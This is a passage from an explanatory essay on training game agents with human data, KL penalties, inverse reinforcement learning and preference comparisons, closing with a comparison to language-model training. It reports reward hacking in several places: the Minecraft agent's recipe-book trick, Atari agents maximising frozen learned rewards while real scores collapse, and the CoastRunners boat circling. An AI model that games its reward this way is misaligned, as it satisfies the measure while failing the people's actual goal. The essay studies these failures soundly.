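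where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the probability of a move is proportional to its human probability times exp(value / λ).

Suppose there are three moves, and people prefer the worst of them:

| Move | Human probability | Value | Agent, λ = 0.1 | Agent, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

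With λ at 0.1, the three products are 0.70 × e⁵ ≈ 104, 0.25 × e^5.5 ≈ 61 and 0.05 × e⁶ ≈ 20. Dividing each by their sum, 185, gives the probabilities in the table. The agent still plays A, the most common human move, most often. With λ at 0.02, C's advantage of 0.1 over A multiplies its chances relative to A's by e⁵ (about 148) instead of e (about 2.7), so the agent usually plays C, which one person in 20 would choose.

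If the example had a fourth move with a value of 1.0 that people never play, the agent would never play it either, for any λ above zero, because the move's weight is multiplied by its human probability of zero. In practice, a network rarely gives a legal move a probability of exactly zero. If it gave this one a probability of one in a million, the agent would play it about once in 8,400 times with λ at 0.1, and almost every time with λ at 0.02. But many programs consider only the moves that a network ranks as likely, which rules out the rest completely.

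### AlphaStar needed more than a human starting point

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. They can see only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

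AlphaStar used human recordings both before and during reward training. It first learned to imitate 971,000 games by players from the top 22%, then trained further on 16,000 games that much stronger players had won. The resulting policy ranked above 84% of players before any reward training. Reward training started from this policy and included a KL penalty for moving away from it. In some training games, the agent also received extra reward for following a strategy from a human recording, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units.

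To find out how much each step mattered, the researchers ran shorter experiments on a single map, with both sides playing the same race:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reward training | 936 |
| Reward training that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never does anything scores 0, and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418. The agent without human data would therefore lose about three games in four to the very easy bot. It might have improved with more training, but it needed to improve a great deal. Reward training that only started from the imitator scored 84 points more than imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised the score by another 380.

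The agent had trouble because it couldn't discover good strategies by chance. AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Suppose an agent has learned to fight reasonably well with ground troops. To discover that aircraft are useful, it must construct the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and fly them well. Its first attempts are clumsy and lose games, so training makes them rarer, and the agent stops building aircraft before it learns to use them.

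An agent that starts by imitating people already uses aircraft in some of its games. Reward training can still remove that habit if the agent hasn't yet learned to win with aircraft. The penalty for departing from human play discourages this.

Vinyals and colleagues used the penalty to find and keep a variety of strong strategies, not to make AlphaStar resemble people, and they didn't report how well the final agent predicted human actions. Some resemblance seems to have survived, however. The agent could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to exploit this, which the team attributes to its initial training on human games.

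A single imitator may not supply enough variety. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a Tencent project, followed AlphaStar's setup with far less computing power, and within five days its agents had narrowed to a few strategies. The team then made six more starting policies, each trained further on recordings that featured particular units or strategies. The resulting agent won 14 of 15 games against three highly ranked players. The team also changed other parts of the training, so the result can't be attributed to the extra policies alone.

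### Getting to a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft

Human data made an even bigger difference in Minecraft. OpenAI's Video PreTraining, the model behind the cloning baseline in the 2022 BASALT competition, was first trained only to imitate people. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used about 70,000 hours of suitable videos from the web, but the videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed. The team paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. A network learned from these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and then labelled the web videos. The main model was trained on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.

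The clone could chop down trees and occasionally make a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made 0.19 tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44.

The researchers then set a goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. More often than not, a skilled person takes over 20 minutes to make one. The hand-written reward gave points for each item on the way, from logs to iron tools to diamonds. It gave more points for later items and fewer for items that players need in bulk.

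| Starting point for reward training | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | No human model to stay close to | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but didn't learn to smelt iron |
| Clone trained further on the first minutes of games | Yes | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Clone trained further on the first minutes of games | No | Stalled at crafting tables |

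An agent that starts with random settings has almost no chance of earning its first points. Even when facing a tree, it must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get one log. If it has a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step, the chance of 60 presses in a row is (½)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

The run without the penalty failed for a different reason. While the agent was learning to collect logs and make planks, it wasn't yet earning any reward for later skills, such as making a pickaxe. Training probably overwrote those skills before the agent had the materials to use them. As in StarCraft, the agent started with habits learned from human data, and the penalty stopped it from losing them too soon.

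The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its games and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. People were still much better at the last step, making the diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of games.

Staying close to human play didn't prevent reward exploitation. In Minecraft, a player can make an item appear without crafting it by clicking it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The player can't use the item, but the reward program counted it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent trained from the general clone learned this trick, but the one trained from the early-game clone did not. It says the trick kept the first agent from learning even the steps towards a basic pickaxe. That doesn't fit well with Baker and colleagues' account, in which the first agent got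 as far as iron ore, but both accounts say it stopped progressing while the other agent continued.

The KL penalty is weak against tricks like this because each click is fairly ordinary. If people do something with probability p in a given situation, an agent that always does it has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) there. The penalty for always doing what one person in 100 does is therefore only 4.6λ, so the agent benefits from any trick that adds more reward than that.

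DreamerV3 later collected diamonds by reinforcement learning from scratch, so starting from human play isn't strictly necessary to reach them. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings to predict how the game responds to each action, then practised earning reward in a simulation made of those predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes it as the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Dreamer 4 did much better than OpenAI's clone while using a hundredth of the data, and it also beat clones built on its own predictive model.

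In October 2026, a team of four agents running on the Gemini 4 Argon model finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that this took 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents had no reward for intermediate steps and no recordings of play. The model had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and the agents played by writing code instead of using a screen and keyboard. Their programs could detect blocks behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent would play as people do. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen remains much harder.

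### Search can make a chess program more human

AlphaStar and Video PreTraining applied the penalty during training. A program can also apply it when choosing a move, by searching ahead without straying far from what people would play. Earlier work had found that search made Maia, the chess imitator, worse at predicting people's moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) got the opposite result by changing one setting.

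That setting was c in AlphaZero's search formula, which works much like λ when the network imitates people. A large c keeps the search close to human choices, and a small one lets it follow the estimated values. Jacob and colleagues gave Maia 50 look-aheads per move and varied c. They did the same with a Go network trained on professional games. The figures show how often each program's first choice was the human move:

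| Program | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search helped, but relying on it too much hurt. As with Allie, the improvement was larger for stronger players, and a smaller c worked best for them.

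With some settings, adding search let the network win more than 90% of games against the same network without search, and also predict human moves better. Play could become both stronger and more human-like over this range because the networks that only imitated people were weaker than the people they copied. The researchers didn't test their programs against human players, as Allie's researchers later did with theirs.

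The chess program *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) extends this to much higher ratings. It adds a small network to Maia-3, which is left unchanged. In each position, Stockfish scores Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, and the network then adjusts their probabilities. The network is trained to predict the move the person played, not to win, so it learns from data how much weight to give Stockfish's scores. Its adjustments start at zero, so before training Matilda plays exactly like Maia-3.

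The table shows how often the first choice matched the human move. These figures also include a small adjustment for each player's personal style:

| Players' rating | Maia-3 | Matilda |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| 3000 and above | 61.1% | 68.4% |

Matilda was trained on engine scores and extra games by elite players. Carlson also trained versions on the same data without the scores. Judging by this comparison, the improvement at ratings above 2800 came from the scores rather than the extra games. It was largest in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. Predicting players at that level evidently requires information about which moves fail.

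The top band contains only 105 players after the removal of engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Those accounts produced between 76% and 98% of the raw positions from players rated above 3000, so a model trained on the unfiltered data would have learned mostly how computers play.

### Hanabi and Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues also tried the penalty in Hanabi. They trained an imitator on about 236,000 games between people, added a search, and combined the two with the formula for π(a). Then they checked how well each version predicted human moves and how many of the 25 possible points it scored with a copy of itself:

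| | Imitation only | λ = 10 | λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 | Search without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves predicted | 63.6% | About the same | 62.4% | 56.0% | 25.3% |
| Average score | 8.8 | 15.2 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 20.2 |

The imitator scores so little partly because it sometimes picks unlikely moves, and a team that makes three invalid plays loses all its points. When it always picks its most likely move, it averages 19.7 points. The penalised search avoids most of these losses while keeping people's conventions for hints.

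A small penalty even raised the score. Each copy's search assumes that its partner will play like the imitator, and the penalty keeps that assumption roughly true. Without the penalty, both copies play less like the imitator, which makes the assumption less accurate. None of these games involved a human partner, so they don't show how well people would play with the agent.

The board game Diplomacy tests this. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and a player who never cooperates is unlikely to win. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through moves.

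DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data, is superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found that in the seven-player version, a single DORA did no better than average among agents trained on human data, while a single agent trained on human data did badly among DORAs. DORA had learned ways of cooperating that worked only with copies of itself, as the self-play agents had in Overcooked.

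Diplomacy has seven players who can help one another, so there may be many workable sets of conventions, and people use only some of them. More training doesn't steer an agent towards the ones people use. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that an agent still drifted away from human play when its self-play started from a model that imitated people but had no penalty for departing from that model.

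Jacob and colleagues' method for Diplomacy, piKL, adds the penalty to the search. With the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than a search without the penalty.

### Different values of λ for different players

A single λ treats all players as if they calculated equally carefully. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values and called the result DiL-piKL, for distributional lambda piKL. On each turn after the first, the program does the following:

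1. A network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program simulates the turn many times. Each time, every player draws a λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then chooses orders by weighing their value so far against their human probability.
3. The agent chooses its real orders with λ at 0.0001, the lowest value.

The agent predicts that the others will play roughly like people, while it plays mostly for its own score. In the three-move example, if half the players had a λ of 0.1 and half had 0.02, the agent would predict moves A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.31, 0.30 and 0.39, and would have to prepare for all three. On the first turn, the program uses higher values of λ and sets the agent's own to 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

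Self-play training uses the same calculation and keeps the human model fixed throughout. The researchers trained two agents this way, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. If nobody won outright, each player's score was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. An average player would score one-seventh, or about 14%. These are some of the 43 participants who played at least five games, with one standard error after each score:

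| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus is clearly at expert level, but the error margins are too wide to show that it is better than the best people. Its lead over DORA is much larger than the uncertainty, which is good evidence that human data matters when the agent has to cooperate with people.

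Of Diplodocus's rivals, BRBot is the most similar in design. It learned to maximise its score against a plain clone of human players, much like the Overcooked agent that trained alongside a clone. The tournament results don't show whether BRBot or Diplodocus is stronger, but against a mixed group of other agents BRBot scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The clone plays very bad moves more often than people do, so BRBot probably learned to rely on them.

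Three expert players also reviewed games by the four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus in all three categories: the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. However, one expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. The expert who admired Diplodocus-Low described Diplodocus-High as "a boring human" and considered it both the most human-like agent and the one they would least like to work with.

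The experts agreed more about DORA. One observed that it repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack, and made no allowance for players who would rather take revenge than play their best move. DORA trained against copies of itself, so it would have learned little about spite.

### Who decides how far to trust people?

A designer has to choose λ, and its effect depends on the units of the reward. Jacob and colleagues used a much larger λ in Hanabi than in Diplomacy because Hanabi's values cover a much wider range. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves λ unchanged, the penalty becomes a tenth as strong relative to the reward.

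In the simplified boat race, which uses invented numbers, circling in the lagoon earned 540 points and finishing earned 500. If we treat these as the only two moves and assume that one player in 1,000 circles, then with λ at 10 the extra 40 points multiply the odds of circling by e⁴, about 55, and the boat circles about 5% of the time. With λ at 5, it circles about 75% of the time. If somebody then extends the time limit so that circling earns 720 points, the boat almost always circles, even with λ at 10. The penalty can make up for a mistake in the reward only if it is large enough relative to the mistake.

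Raising λ does not remove a fault that is common among people. Suppose 30% of drivers shove a rival at some corner, and shoving earns slightly more reward than driving cleanly. The formula then makes the agent shove at least 30% of the time, whatever λ is. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty for contact or remove those drivers from the recordings.

Data can help the designer choose λ once she has decided what the agent is for. If it should predict people, she can try several values on recordings the model hasn't trained on, or let a network learn the weighting, as Carlson did. If it should win, she can pick the value that wins most. These aims can require very different values. In Hanabi, a λ of 10 kept the imitator's accuracy, while 0.5 gave the highest score in the table. If she wants an agent that people enjoy playing with, she has to ask the players, because neither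 accuracy nor score measures enjoyment.

λ is therefore a written judgement about how far to trust people, much as a reward is a written judgement about what matters in the game. The right amount of trust may also vary within a game. A racing designer might trust drivers on how much room to leave a rival but not on when to brake, since Sony's agent found faster ways through corners than the champions had. One λ for the whole race can't express that. She could set a high value near other cars and a low one on an empty track, but then she has to decide how near is near, and write that down too.

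## Can the reward itself be learned from people?

The agents that combined human data with reward training in StarCraft, Minecraft and Diplomacy still took their reward from the game's rules or a designer's list. Nobody has such a list for sharing a corner politely. A designer can instead use a learned reward, which means fitting a model to what people do, or to what they say they prefer, and training the agent to maximise the model's output.

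### Working backwards from play

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded play to infer a reward that would make the play sensible. For example, if drivers keep slowing down behind a rival in narrow corners, a reward for progress alone doesn't explain their behaviour, but adding a penalty for contact does.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two of the three researchers behind the shaping theorem, set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. A reward such as "get round quickly without touching anyone" also applies to a track with no recordings of people driving, and an agent that maximises it may drive better than the people whose driving the reward was learned from.

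The program needs an assumption about how a player's reward leads to actions. Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the expert's play beats every alternative by some margin. Many later methods assume instead that people choose better actions more often, which researchers call noisy rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the player can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If drivers at some spot brake 80% of the time and lift off the accelerator 20% of the time, Q for braking must be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, higher than Q for lifting off. The program adjusts the reward until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

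Even unlimited recordings wouldn't identify the reward exactly, because potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing the best play. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof. This ambiguity does little harm if the designer only wants to train an agent for the same game, because rewards that differ only by such shaping lead to the same behaviour.

### A father who keeps losing at chess

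A worse ambiguity appears when the player may be making mistakes. Imagine a father who loses every game of chess to his daughter by leaving his queen where she can take it. Several explanations fit his moves equally well:

| What he wants | How he turns wishes into moves | What an agent with his reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Badly | Try to win |
| To lose | Well | Try to lose |
| Nothing in particular | Plays these moves whatever he wants | Anything at all |
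| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly | Make the same moves |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this happens with any player. They split a player into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the player's skill and all their biases. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its negative:

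(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If we negate both the planner and the reward, the minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A player who wants to win but plays badly can therefore make exactly the same moves as one who wants to lose and is good at it.

Watching more games doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the player would do in every situation. Even if the father beats everyone at his club, his moves can't rule out that he wants to win every game and plays badly only against his daughter, though most people would conclude that he lets her win.

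Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The opposite pair adds only two minus signs to that program, so it is about as simple as the original. The last two explanations in the table are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a list of the player's moves. A realistic explanation also has to include how strong each of the player's biases is and when it operates. The researchers argue that this makes it longer, though they don't prove it.

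They also describe a poker hand in which Alice calls with a full house when Bob could conceivably hold four tens. She may want his money and think her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a program, an observer might be able to tell which by checking whether it estimates its chances from its own cards and the shared ones or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean.

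### What breaks the tie

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a program needs some of these assumptions too. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't supply them.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried out a few assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One was that a player plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since a player could be consistently bad at getting what they want. So the researchers also assumed either that the player is close to optimal, or that the observer already knows what the player wants in some of the tasks.

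Their players were simulated, and walked around small grids in which some squares gave rewards or penalties. Some players planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. The program inferred each player's reward, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward an agent would collect by maximising it:

| What the program assumed | Average over 12 kinds of player |
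|---|---|
| The player plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The player is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The player's reward is known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The player is close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how well the player plans | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Learning the biases helped, but the network that learned them could only approximate planning, which reduced the share of the reward it recovered. For a player who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for either learning method.

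In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the known reward behind it. The network then infers the reward behind new behaviour directly, without needing a theory of how people plan. It performed almost as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. It can also learn from gestures, as long as people gesture the same way in training and in use.

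A game studio could collect such data by asking some testers to play for gold and others for speed. Collecting it for good manners would be harder, because somebody would first have to label situations with the right reward for manners, which is what the studio lacked in the first place.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a program that wrongly treats a biased person as noisily rational can do worse than one that ignores the person's behaviour and keeps its initial guess. The program also gives no warning that its assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the method still returns a definite reward when people don't choose as it assumes, but that reward may not be theirs.

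*Human irrationality* also found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one, if the program knows the bias. A perfectly skilled driver might pass a centimetre from the wall whether he dislikes scraping it a little or a lot. But a driver who overestimates the danger leaves more room the more he dislikes scraping the wall, so the program can infer how much he minds from his distance.

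*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tries to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. A few actions often fit several combinations of these, and the program keeps all of them as possibilities. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to learn a reward that leads to roughly the same best replies as the true one. Even that can be impossible if the program has only watched the players use one fixed pair of policies.

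### Judging clips instead of playing

Someone who can't drive well may still recognise good driving. In learning from comparisons, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The usual model says that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability that A is chosen is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. This is the Elo formula with clips in place of players, and one unit of reward equals about 174 rating points.

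A clip's reward, r(A), is usually the sum of the rewards that a network gives to each moment in it. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. If judges keep preferring clips without a shove to similar clips with one, training tends to lower the reward for shoves, even though no judge wrote a penalty for them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to comparisons. A judge who always picked the worse clip by mistake would make the same choices as one with the opposite taste. The formula assumes that judges tend to pick the clip they prefer. This is more plausible for someone choosing between two clips than for someone playing chess, because choosing takes much less skill.

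### Nine Atari games in 2018

An early large test of this approach combined comparisons with demonstrations. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the score from their agents and did the following:

1. The agent learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester.
2. It played, and a judge compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
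3. A network learned a reward from the comparisons.
4. The agent trained on that reward, the judge compared new clips, and the cycle repeated.

In most runs, the judge was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. This let the researchers run many experiments and compare the learned reward with the real score. With up to 6,800 comparisons per game, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. They beat the human expert in two, Pong and the racing game Enduro.

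The table shows average scores in five of the games. The agents in the last column used the same training algorithm but received the real score throughout, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' play:

| Game | Human expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
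| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The expert was poor at Pong and Enduro, which made superhuman play easier in those games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points a player gets for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. A judge gives the same answer when preferring 11 points to 10 as when preferring 100 to 10, so the size of the difference has to come from other comparisons.

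The researchers also hired people as judges, who did better than the program in one game and clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, where dying costs no points, they marked down deaths and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were also plain mistakes.

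Agents can exploit a learned reward much as the CoastRunners boat exploited a hand-written one. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents from scratch on these fixed networks. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents collected more and more of the learned reward while their real scores collapsed.

Such tricks didn't last when the judge kept comparing new clips, because the judge could mark them down once the agent began using them. But somebody has to keep watching while the agent learns. At the researchers' assumed rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons for a single game take about nine hours.

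### Three jump pads in Bleeding Edge

Microsoft researchers later applied the training sequence used for chat assistants to Bleeding Edge, the team action game from the wall-scraping experiment (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*). Each match begins on a small island, where players run to one of three jump pads that throw them onto the main island. The trip takes about ten seconds, and the agent receives only the picture on the screen. The researchers wanted to train an agent that always uses the same pad.

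The team began by training an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play. In 1,000 attempts, it reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as people do. An agent acting at random never reached one. The imitating agent's failures were partly due to distribution shift. The recordings featured all 13 characters and included what happened before each moment, while the test used one character and started the agent with an empty memory.

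The researchers then trained the clone further on 300 chosen recordings of that character, 100 for each pad. After that, it reached a pad 89% of the time and used the three pads more evenly. A network trained only on the 300 recordings reached one about 80% of the time. If that network missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind, whereas the clone could turn round and try again. None of the 300 recordings showed anyone doing that, so the clone had probably learned it from the ordinary play.

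To learn a reward, the team collected 1,000 of the agent's own attempts and compared them in pairs. The preferences were synthetic, generated by a rule that ranked the chosen pad first, then the other pads, then failure, and favoured quicker attempts within each group. The reward network reused what the agent had already learned about the game, and 100 comparisons, which a person could make in under an hour, were enough for it to predict more than 90% of the rule's choices.

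A reward network built on random, untrained features was much less reliable. Its accuracy for the right-hand pad fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. The researchers suspect that it learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began. A learned reward can therefore rely on the wrong clue, as a cloned driver can rely on the brake light.

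Finally, the agent practised with the learned reward for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play. This worked for the left pad, but the success rate for the right pad was only about 40%. The agent could start from four places, and from the two on the right it almost never went to the right-hand pad, so it had few successes to learn from. The team solved this by having the agent imitate the top 20% of its attempts, as scored by the reward network, before practising. The success rate then rose to nearly 100% for either pad.

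Jelley and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer at this stage, which is probably why they didn't need a KL penalty to keep the agent close to its earlier behaviour. The result is encouraging for the method, but the experiment didn't involve a preference that was hard to write down, since a program that knows the character's location could check which pad it reached with one line of code. Microsoft's earlier experiment, in which a designer made 50 comparisons, came closer to testing such a preference, although its task was much smaller.

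### Starting with an agent that already plays well

*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALIGN-GAP, a method for making an already strong agent play more like a certain group of people. It needs only about ten recorded games from the group and no judges. It pairs pieces of those recordings with pieces of the agent's play and always counts the human piece as the winner. A network then learns a reward from these pairs with the logistic formula.

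Training the agent directly on this reward often ruined it. On one task with a simulated running robot, the player to be copied scored 105 and the agent started at 103. After direct training, the agent scored almost nothing. Liu and colleagues made two changes. They subtract the reward that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations, so the agent gains only by improving on its old habits. They also introduce the new reward gradually:

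reward = (1 − α) × game reward + α × (learned reward − learned reward of the old actions)

α rises from 0 to 1 during training. A quarter of the way through, the game's own reward still has a weight of 75%. With both changes, the agent on the running task finished about 1 point from its target.

ALIGN-GAP came closer to the target's score than the other methods on 17 of 21 tasks. Liu and colleagues also compared the play itself because, as they acknowledge, a matching score doesn't prove a matching style. In the shooting game Space Invaders, play in one group of recordings concentrated on the second and fourth columns of invaders, and play in another concentrated on the left side. The retrained agents showed similar patterns.

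However, the "human" players in the 12 robot tasks were other programs, trained on rewards with different weights. The Atari recordings came from a Google collection that appears to contain games by trained agents too. So the study shows that one program can adopt another program's style from ten games, but not whether this would work as well with people.

ALIGN-GAP also can't separate a group's preferences from its faults. If the recorded drivers ram their rivals and the agent doesn't, the reward network learns to favour ramming. A judge comparing two clips could vote against it.

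### When the judges disagree

Judges can choose between kinds of play that none of them could perform, but the learned reward combines their choices into a single number. Suppose 60% of them prefer an aggressive overtake and 40% prefer a cautious one. The formula scores the aggressive clip higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If the two manoeuvres are otherwise equal, an agent that maximises this reward will overtake aggressively every time, even though 40% of the judges preferred caution. A clone trained on drivers with the same split would overtake cautiously 40% of the time.

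A single number can't represent circular preferences either, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Suppose three judges rank three drivers, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, a different pair prefers B to C, and another pair prefers C to A. The best the formula can do is give all three drivers the same reward.

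Replacing people with an AI judge makes comparisons cheaper but doesn't remove the disagreement between people. In the Gran Turismo experiments, Ma and colleagues had a model describe clips of two drivers side by side, because its descriptions were more useful for comparing drivers than for judging one alone. A second model then had to choose one driver over the other, even where people might have split evenly.

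A designer could learn a separate reward for each group of players, but each group would need its own judges. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes agents for Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West that can switch style on request, without a reward learned from people. The agents trained with incentives and practice situations that designers created for each style.

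## Do the findings from games hold for language models?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude learns partly by imitation, partly from a hand-written reward and partly from a learned one. Its developers begin with behavioural cloning, training a network on a huge amount of human-written text to predict each next word (strictly, each next piece of a word). The objective is the same as the copying driver's, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

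The developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. When a program can check an answer, as in arithmetic or programming, they reward the model for passing the check. For qualities a program can't check, such as tact, they use a reward learned from people's comparisons of replies. Microsoft trained its Bleeding Edge agent in the same sequence, but a rule made the comparisons instead of people.

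| Training stage | What the model learns from | A similar game agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | What people wrote | Maia, which predicts people's chess moves |
| Training on checked answers | A program's verdict, such as whether code passes its tests | The CoastRunners boat, which learned from the game's points |
| Training on human ratings | A network fitted to people's choices | The Atari agents whose judges compared clips |

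Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models as agents trained on reward with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model, much like AlphaStar. Because these models combine imitation with reward optimisation, findings about pure imitators or pure reward-maximisers carry over only in part.

### Where the comparison fails

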